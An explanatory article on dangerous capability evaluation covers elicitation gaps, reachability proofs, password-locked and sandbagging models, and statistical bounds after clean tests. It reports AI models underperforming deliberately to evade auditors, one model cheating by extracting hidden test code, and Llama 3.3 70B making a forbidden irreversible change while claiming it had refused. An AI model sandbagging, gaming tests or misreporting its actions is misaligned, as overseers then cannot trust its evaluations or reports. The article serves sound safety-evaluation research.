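# Formal upper bounds and empirical elicitation in dangerous capability evaluation

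## Two kinds of bound on what an AI agent can do

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The system is often an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, read files or send messages over many steps. Evaluators usually give the agent a harmless stand-in for the harmful task and record whether it succeeds. The agent has a dangerous capability if it can complete the harmful task under some prompting, with some set of tools or after some further training.

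Evaluation is hard because an agent that fails with a plain instruction may succeed with a better prompt, a debugger, fifty attempts or a round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Elicitation is the effort to get an AI's best performance by such means. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and the best that anyone could have obtained. Evaluators cannot calculate it from their results, because they know only the performance they obtained. The agent itself may widen the gap by sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test, either deliberately or because someone trained it to. Elicitation overlaps with red-teaming, in which people or AI agents try to make a system produce a harmful outcome. That system often includes the filters, permissions and monitors around the model.

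Evaluators also differ in what they measure. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the dangerous capabilities of language models, observes that existing evaluations typically report one number: accuracy on hazardous knowledge, refusal rate, or the severity of harmful answers. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so knowledge alone overstates the risk. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions on the few it answers. Severity is measured only on the answers a model gives. Refusal rate is the most misleading of the three as a guide to what an agent can do, because it records what a model refused to do under one set of prompts.

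### Why developers need a capability ruled out

Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing the risks of their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says these frameworks name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds above which a system needs additional safeguards. A developer that wants to go ahead without those safeguards therefore has to claim that its system is below the threshold. A test that found nothing is weaker evidence for this negative claim than it appears to be.

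A safety case lets others check such a claim. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Their illustrative case for a then-current model uses an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because the AI could not cause the harm even if it tried. In this case, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or higher. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

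In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra, a model it was developing, because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cyber capability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and below Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted network and tool access, and monitored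 every agentic use of the model, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* did not announce that the model met the threshold until 1 September, after more evaluations. For 25 days the company had acted on a capability it had neither confirmed nor ruled out. OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as newly introduced, alongside evaluations of both models and safeguards at each stage of development.

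### Capability and inability as quantified claims

The difference between finding a capability and ruling it out is a difference of logic, and a little notation makes it plain. Call a condition of the environment that must never occur, such as a confidential file being public, a dangerous state, and write D for it. Write E for the collection of all ways of running the agent. Each member e of E fixes a prompt, a set of tools, the surrounding program that feeds results back to the model (its scaffold), any fine-tuning, and the number of attempts. Then:

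- Capability: there is some e in E under which the agent reaches D.
- Inability: for every e in E, the agent does not reach D.

Each statement is the negation of the other, but they need very different evidence. One success proves the capability claim by supplying the required e, while one failure rules out only one member of E. If E had twelve members, evaluators could try all twelve, and if every attempt failed, they would have a proof of inability. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) accepts 10^500 different prompts of just a hundred tokens, even before anyone varies the tools or the training, so evaluators could never test every member of E.

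This is why researchers say that tests give lower bounds. A lower bound is a level of capability that someone has shown the AI to reach, and an upper bound is a level of capability, or a set of outcomes, that someone has shown it not to exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability, but that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the AI's best performance.

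Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built the same asymmetry into a small mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and assume that an AI always fails tests aimed above its true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detected danger, so it can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, r(u), at each level u. The probability that every test fails to detect danger between a policy threshold and the AI's true level is exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken over that range. If the sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit of danger and the AI is one unit past the threshold, the evaluators miss the crossing with probability e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. The single scale is a big simplification. *FUSE* keeps its measurements separate because an ability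 estimate, a rubric score and a proportion have no common unit and so can't be added together.

Even showing that an agent can do something takes some care. Agents choose their outputs partly at random, and a program that types random characters could in principle produce any exploit, so "reaches" has to mean more than one lucky success. Graders also make mistakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) accounts for this by asking for a reproduced success and giving the procedure a false-positive probability ε. The success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 0.05. Kaur finds that a null result on a rare harm barely changes the odds that the model is incapable under any elicitation procedure.

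Clean results can still be good evidence on a separate question, how often a harm occurs. But Kaur points out that an observed rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. A low rate from one way of testing therefore doesn't establish inability, which is a claim about every way of testing.

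What goes into E depends on what counts as the agent. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes two natural places to draw the boundary. If the agent is the bare model, a new prompt or a tool result is another input to the same agent, while fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers that training sets) and so makes a different agent. If the agent is the deployed system, changing its scaffold or tools also makes a different agent. A developer who draws the boundary tightly gets a smaller E and a claim that is easier to defend, but the claim does not cover someone who steals the weights and fine-tunes them. For a dangerous capability in the broad sense defined above, all these variations belong in E.

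How much elicitation is enough also depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, so they could in principle succeed by being better at elicitation than any attacker. That may not be enough for an AI acting on its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

### Four nested sets of behaviour

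There are two ways to bound what an AI agent can do, by testing the agent or by proving something about the environment in which it acts. Bova and colleagues mention a proposal of the second kind by Dalrymple and others (2024), which is to use technical methods to verify that an AI does not behave harmfully in a sufficiently rich model of the world. They leave open whether developers could carry out strong forms of this proposal before deployment.

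To see how the two routes relate, fix one environment and one interface, the interface being the list of actions the environment accepts from the agent. Call a sequence of actions, together with its effects, a behaviour. There are then four sets of behaviour to keep track of:

1. Observed: what evaluators saw the agent do, and could reproduce.
2. Elicitable: what the agent can do under some elicitation.
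3. Possible: what any actor at all could do through the same interface, however skilled or lucky.
4. Modelled: what a mathematical description of the environment allows.

Observed lies inside Elicitable, since the agent can do whatever it has done. Elicitable lies inside Possible, because the agent can act only through the interface. Whether Possible lies inside Modelled depends on how good the description is.

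That description is an environment model: it specifies the states an environment can be in and how each action changes them. Reachability analysis computes which of those states some sequence of actions can reach. The model is sound if it omits no real behaviour relevant to the dangerous state. It may also include behaviours that cannot really happen, and a model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones is called an over-approximation. The impossible behaviours do not invalidate a proof of safety, because if no behaviour in Modelled ends in D, and Modelled contains Possible, then no behaviour in Possible ends in D either, and so none in Elicitable does. If the model leaves out a real route to D, such as a backup service that copies the folder every night, then Modelled does not contain Possible and the proof does not show that the real environment is safe.

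Red-teamers enlarge Observed when they find a new behaviour, and with effort they push its edge towards the edge of Elicitable. Proofs start from the outside, and an analyst who makes the model more precise removes behaviours that cannot happen, bringing Modelled closer to Possible. *LLM Capability Limits*, a preprint of August 2026, gives a geometric version of this picture, treating elicitation as enlarging an observed "inner hull" and proposing to report an evaluation's coverage as the gap between an inner and an outer boundary.

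Neither method closes the gap between Possible and Elicitable. Suppose an interface accepts a 128-bit key. The sequence of actions that types the right key is in Possible, because the key would work for anyone who typed it. No agent could find it by guessing, since each guess has a chance of about one in 3.4 × 10^38, so the sequence is not in Elicitable unless the key has leaked. Proofs about environments commonly use a havoc model, in which the AI can choose any action its interface allows, with no assumption about its skill or aims. Such a proof needs no evidence about the agent, but it has to include the lucky guess as a real danger.

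When reachability analysis finds a route to D, it produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that leads to the dangerous state. The counterexample is spurious if the route exists only in the model. If the red team has found no attack, the route may be spurious, or it may be real but beyond this agent, like the guessed key. The agent may also be able to take the route, but the red team has not yet elicited it. Trying the sequence by hand in the real environment can show whether the route is spurious. If it is real, evaluators still face the original elicitation problem of determining whether the agent is unable to take it or has just not done so yet.

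### A capability of the agent and a reachable state

Tests and proofs fit on one scale in the nested sets only because the environment is held fixed. Otherwise, the two kinds of claim are about different things. "This agent could write a working exploit" is about the agent, and it remains true wherever anyone runs it. "This file can become public" is about an environment, and with a havoc model its truth doesn't depend on which agent is connected. An inability claim, if someone could establish it, would therefore cover one agent in every environment, while a reachability proof covers every agent in one environment.

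A proof of the second kind therefore gives no information about the first. Suppose an analyst proves that no sequence of tool calls can make a company's file public. The agent connected to those tools may still be able to write exploits, and could do so for a different user with different tools. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", applies to the agent, so no proof about one company's file store could show that Astra was below it.

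An environment can be unsafe even if the agent in it lacks skill. An agent that cannot write an exploit can still publish a folder at the wrong moment if its permissions allow it.

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, the safety argument has to shift from the agent's capabilities to outcomes. OpenAI wrote of Astra that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions by the model itself. Some claims about what a contained agent can bring about can be proved. It is harder to prove that no user will extract an exploit as text, because the danger is then in the content of an answer, and somebody has to define exactly which answers count as dangerous.

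### The file example

A small environment is enough to show how both methods work. An agent handles files for a company. One file is confidential, and there is a shared folder whose contents the agent can publish. Four facts describe the state of the environment, and all four start false:

- R: the agent has read the confidential file.
- W: the agent may write to the shared folder.
- F: the folder holds the confidential text.
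- P: the confidential text is public.

The dangerous state is any state in which P is true. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | Condition for it to have an effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | none | R becomes true |
| Request write access | none; the system grants every request | W becomes true |
| Copy | R and W are both true | F becomes true |
| Publish | F is true | P becomes true |

Calling a tool when its condition does not hold changes nothing, and no tool makes a true fact false again. Each of the four facts is either true or false, so there are 2^4 = 16 conceivable states, and the environment starts with all four false. The havoc model lets the agent call any tool, in any order, any number of times. A red team would instead give a real agent the real tools, try prompts the team chooses, and see whether the text gets out.

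These rules make up the whole environment model. It has no second user, backup service, or email, and the confidential text can reach the public only through the shared folder. The company would have to check whether its real file system is that simple.

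## Why a failed attempt does not show inability

Suppose a red team gives an agent the four file tools, tries every prompt it can think of for a week, and never sees the confidential text become public. To conclude from this list of failed runs that the agent is unable to publish the text, the team has to assume that at least one run came close to the agent's best, that nobody will find a better way to run the agent next month, and that the agent was using its full ability. The argument against reading failure as inability denies all three assumptions:

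1. There are too many ways to run a model for evaluators to search them, so the best one may be among those they never tried.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods, and a method they find after the test may work on the same model that failed it.
3. The model may not have been trying.

Any one of these is enough to invalidate the inference. There is now evidence on how much each of the three matters in practice.

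### What evaluators try, and when they stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, lists its elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. AISI's checklist for researchers is to set a baseline, run a pilot, fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. Researchers can also match the elicitation to a type of attacker, since attackers differ in skill and computing power. AISI cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Fine-tuning is not on the list, and the post's only rule for when to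 stop is to exhaust the prompting techniques.

Prompt search is the step that takes the fewest resources, and it can improve performance a lot when the model has misunderstood the task. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google's Project Zero, gave models programs with a hidden flaw. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 out of 1. Evaluators can also write the first words of the model's answer, which researchers call prefilling. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), prefilling partly recovers ability that training has suppressed. Prompt search usually ends when evaluators run out of ideas or time.

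With tools and scaffolding, an agent can run a candidate exploit, read the error and try again. One sensible point to stop improving this setup is when the transcripts no longer show it causing failures, such as badly formatted tool calls. But the transcripts don't show whether the agent would have succeeded with a tool that nobody thought to provide.

A token budget caps how much a model can read and write in one run. In the file example, making the confidential text public takes at least four tool calls, so a red team that ended each run after three would record a failure for every possible agent. Real caps can have the same effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps for six models on five benchmarks. They gave each model at least five runs per task and let it replace old material with a summary when its context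 filled up.

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
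| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

It makes sense to stop raising the token budget when the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2, where y is the score in percentage points at a given budget, and call growth weak when g is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40 per cent at 25 million tokens and 42 per cent at a cap of 50 million, g is about 6.6, so the evaluators have stopped too early. AISI is working on a similar rule, which it calls a minimum informative budget.

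Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, proposes tracking the cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that this cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as unsuccessful runs continue, and suggests using the low point to choose a budget. That budget is the most economical, but some runs succeed only beyond it, and an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay for more. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10.

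Repeated attempts can be separate runs or several submissions within one run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and the share of tasks solved rose by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points between the first and last submission, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it was not. Someone attacking a computer system often finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so a test that withholds this information may understate the danger. Evaluators can use statistics to decide how many repeats they need, but the result applies only to the method they repeated.

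Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that no prompt known to the evaluators would produce. It requires access to the model's weights and either demonstrations of the task or a reliable way to score the model's attempts. Evaluators can stop when more training no longer improves the model's score on problems they kept out of the training set.

### Results that keep rising with the budget

Most possible prompts are gibberish, and evaluators only have to get near the best result, so the huge number of prompts does not by itself show that they miss much. The first premise matters in practice if results keep improving as the search goes on, and on hacking tasks they do. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.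 In AISI's work with Irregular, the agents solved about 8 per cent of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so there was no obvious point at which to stop.

The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the most capable models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to roughly 14 hours.

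"The Last Ones" is a larger test, a simulated corporate network that AISI built for an agent to attack in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. No model finished with less than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have produced no completions. Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap of 100 million. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the successes show only what the model can do against weak defences.

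Mythos Preview failed another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this doesn't show the model is unable to attack such systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development, was the first model to complete both ranges. The newer checkpoint has different weights, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier one could have done the same, but it shows how quickly a failure can become outdated as evidence about a model still in development.

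A score that barely rises with more attempts can still understate what a model can do. On Glazunov and Brand's crash-finding tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash with a plain prompt scored 0.21 after ten attempts and 0.22 after twenty. With tools, it scored 0.53 after twenty attempts and 0.67 after forty. On HealthBench, larger budgets added almost nothing, but resubmission raised the share of answers above a pass mark by 14.2 points. This gain credits the model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak growth as a property of their protocol, which other tools or scaffolds might change.

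### Naptime and the published negative result

Naptime is the best-known example of a better method developed after the test. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in programs. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that the language models of the time did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation. Each model received a whole source file and had to reply with one input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out any reasoning.

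Glazunov and Brand thought that no human researcher could work that way. They built Naptime, a scaffold that gives a model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran the original prompt, which lets a reader separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to make a program write past the end of a block of memory:

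| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo went from the 0.05 that Meta had published to a perfect score without further training. Most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason, since twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of capability to benefit from such a complex setup, and that smaller models also scored lower because the prompt did not mention a vulnerability.

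The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption", overstates a real gain from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand had added software that makes memory errors easier to detect, and with the original prompt this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the test programs also contained an unintended easy crash. Once they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 after twenty attempts with Naptime and 0.32 without.

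Naptime overturned Meta's measurement more clearly than it did Meta's forecast. Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter in security researchers' daily work. Isolated puzzles always contain a bug, while much of real research is finding where to look.

### Models that hold back

When an ordinary model fails a task, evaluators cannot easily tell whether it performed below its ability, because its true ability is unknown. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they could measure the ability with the password, they could also measure how much of it each elicitation method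 recovered without the password.

AISI and its partners used the same technique to test evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones. "Cedar" was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a broad range of tasks unless given a password. "Oak" underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. It performed at its full ability when the indentation was two spaces.

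The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. It had tried sixteen system prompts, including deliberately irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but the honest models each improved with different prompts, some by more than Cedar did. After 80 more hours, with permission to fine-tune, the team caught Cedar but still classified only two models correctly.

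The game shows that a sandbagging model can evade a serious search that relies on prompting. It had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round, which is too few to estimate detection rates. It also doesn't show that models in use today sandbag, because the red team directly trained its models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that without such training, current models that sandbagged would probably not reliably escape detection, although they offer no strong assurance. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous capability with a technique that only hides it.

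### Why evaluation awareness weakens a failure more than a success

A model that sandbags to avoid restrictions has to recognise when someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluation awareness matters far more for negative results than for positive ones, because a model that knows it is being tested can fail on purpose but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

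The size of the difference is easy to calculate. Let s be the probability that a capable model recognises the test and hides its ability on every attempt, m the probability that it fails an honest attempt, and ε, as before, the procedure's false-positive probability. If honest attempts are independent, n failures in a row multiply the odds that the model is incapable by

(1 − ε) / (s + (1 − s)mⁿ).

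With ε = 0.05, as in Kaur's example, and m = 0.5, ten failures multiply the odds that the model is incapable by about 970 if there is no chance of hiding. A 10 per cent chance of hiding reduces that factor to about 9, and further failures cannot raise it above 9.5. A success within the ten attempts multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 20 without hiding and about 18 with a 10 per cent chance of it.

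Success can still be false if the agent cheats. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

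| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure is a reasonable penalty, but the failure is poor evidence of inability because the agent might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

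METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### When failure after serious effort is real evidence

Defenders of capability testing can fairly reply that fine-tuning often recovers hidden skills, so a model that still fails after fine-tuning probably lacks the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues found that on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of what they had hidden, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. In the auditing game, Cedar performed better after training on one correct transcript than it did with the password.

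Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that a few examples can unlock such models, and as a case where anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, recovered hidden performance. The same training recovered nothing in Taylor and colleagues' own game. They point out that earlier researchers often used training examples much more similar to the test.

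How well this evidence applies to a dangerous capability evaluation depends first on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the models' hidden capability. Evaluators testing whether an AI exceeds human experts may have no good demonstrations to train it on.

Evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct attempts and so needs only a way to recognise success. This suits hacking, because it is easy to tell whether an exploit worked. But the model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the method on models trained to hide their skill by imitating a weaker model. They recovered most of the hidden coding skill but had much less success in mathematics, where the weaker model hardly ever found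 a correct solution.

The training also has to cover the task in question. Fine-tuning Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on hacking. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one hacking demonstration would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen better transfer, with training on one subject often unlocking the model's ability in others, but the model in those experiments was also hiding its ability in the training subject. When they trained on a subject where the model hid nothing, the training was not very effective.

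A harder condition to check is that the model doesn't resist the training. Password-locked models have no strategy for resisting it, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. A sandbagging model might perform well when it suspects it is being trained and hold back otherwise. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since built models that keep withholding answers despite prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning.

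An improvement after fine-tuning does not prove that the model was sandbagging. In one demonstration, training raised an honest model's score on a set of science questions by 10 points. Oak gained about 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. This makes sandbagging hard to detect, but that matters less to someone who wants to know what a model could do, because a capability that appears after light training is still a capability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging on the evaluation task itself instead of relying on detection.

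Failure is therefore the strongest evidence of inability when evaluators have fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations of the task, given it suitable tools and raised the budget until the score stopped rising. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to have a hidden skill of the kind studied in these experiments. Fine-tuning alone would not justify that conclusion, because Greenblatt and colleagues designed their locks to imitate skills that the right prompt could reveal, and they note that such tests may provide little evidence about what new tools or more extensive training could add. To infer an upper bound from the failure, evaluators also need assumptions about how much further the next method could raise the score.

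## How much a run of clean tests shows

Evaluators who do not know an agent's best performance can still use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it reaches the dangerous state with fixed prompts, tools and budget. They can do this even if the agent never reached that state during testing.

### The upper limit after zero leaks

Suppose the red team runs the file agent 300 times, each time from the same starting state and with a prompt drawn at random from the same pool, and the confidential text never becomes public. Let p be the probability of a leak in one run. If the runs are independent, n clean runs in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. The team can reject every value of p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95 per cent upper limit is

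p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. This is the rule of three, which comes from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who see no complications in more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the exact formula is better. After ten clean runs, it gives a limit of 26 per cent, while 3/n gives 30 per cent.

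For the file agent, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of 0.99 per cent on the chance of a leak per run. If the true chance is at that limit and the company then uses the agent 1,000 times, the chance of no leak is 0.05^(1000/300), or about 0.005 per cent. The clean tests are therefore compatible with anything from no leak ever to a near-certain leak within 1,000 runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any leak in 1,000 runs is below 1 per cent, the team would need about 298,000 clean runs. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's longest hacking runs, they would cost about $3 million.

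The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the team believed before testing. If the team initially thought every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, after 300 clean runs it should expect a leak rate of 1/302, or 0.33 per cent, and a 77 per cent chance of at least one leak in the next 1,000 runs.

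*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can also mislead when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a second agent leaked 15 times in 3,000 runs. Its upper limit is 0.77 per cent, below the first agent's, so a company that ranked the agents by upper limit would choose the one with 15 known leaks over the one with none. But with the same starting beliefs as before, the second agent's expected leak rate is 0.53 per cent, higher than the first agent's 0.33 per cent.

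### Agents that do damage in some runs only

In practice, a model may do damage in only some runs of a task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models office tasks in simulated business software, repeated each task many times, and compared the database before and after every run. One task required the agent to wait for a review board's approval before making an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of this task, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 32.8 per cent.

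At a rate of 5 in 32, a single test misses the problem 84 per cent of the time, and four tests all come out clean slightly more than half the time. Evaluators would need 18 tests to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5 per cent. If the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, they would need about 55.

No model did damage in every run of any task. However, Khurdi had written the tasks to produce intermediate rates and had labelled the Opus runs exploratory in advance, so the experiment is good evidence that intermittent damage exists but poor evidence of how common it is. It also does not rule out tasks that lead to damage in every run. In the main test on new models, Khurdi found five combinations of model and task that produced damage, none of them in every run. This gives an upper limit of 45 per cent on the share of such combinations that produce damage every time.

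Some evaluators run each prompt only once, using greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable next token at every step. Repeating the prompt this way adds no information about what the model does when it samples tokens at random, as deployed models usually do. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful answer in k samples as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the probability that a single answer is harmful. In its tests, most of this risk in the stronger and more safety-tuned models came from prompts that they would answer harmlessly under greedy decoding.

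A run also counts as clean if the check misses the damage. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused, so a grader reading the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. The software's own checks passed 18 of 20 damaging runs by three other models, because the checks covered only the fields that the task mentioned. If a check catches a fraction d of all leaks, n apparently clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/(nd) on the leak rate. A check that caught only one leak in ten would raise the file agent's limit from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

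### What counts as a trial, and when to stop

The formula also assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs of the file agent came from 12 prompts, each used 25 times. Runs with the same prompt tend to end the same way, so together they carry less information than 300 runs with different prompts. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 runs are equivalent to 88 independent ones and the limit is about 3.4 per cent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation to calculate the formal interval. The correction matters even more for skilled red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial requires starting again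 with a different operator or random seed.

Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop testing. A team that restarts its count after each leak will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row from almost any agent, which is enough to claim a limit of 1 per cent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. In their sequential version, evaluators check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

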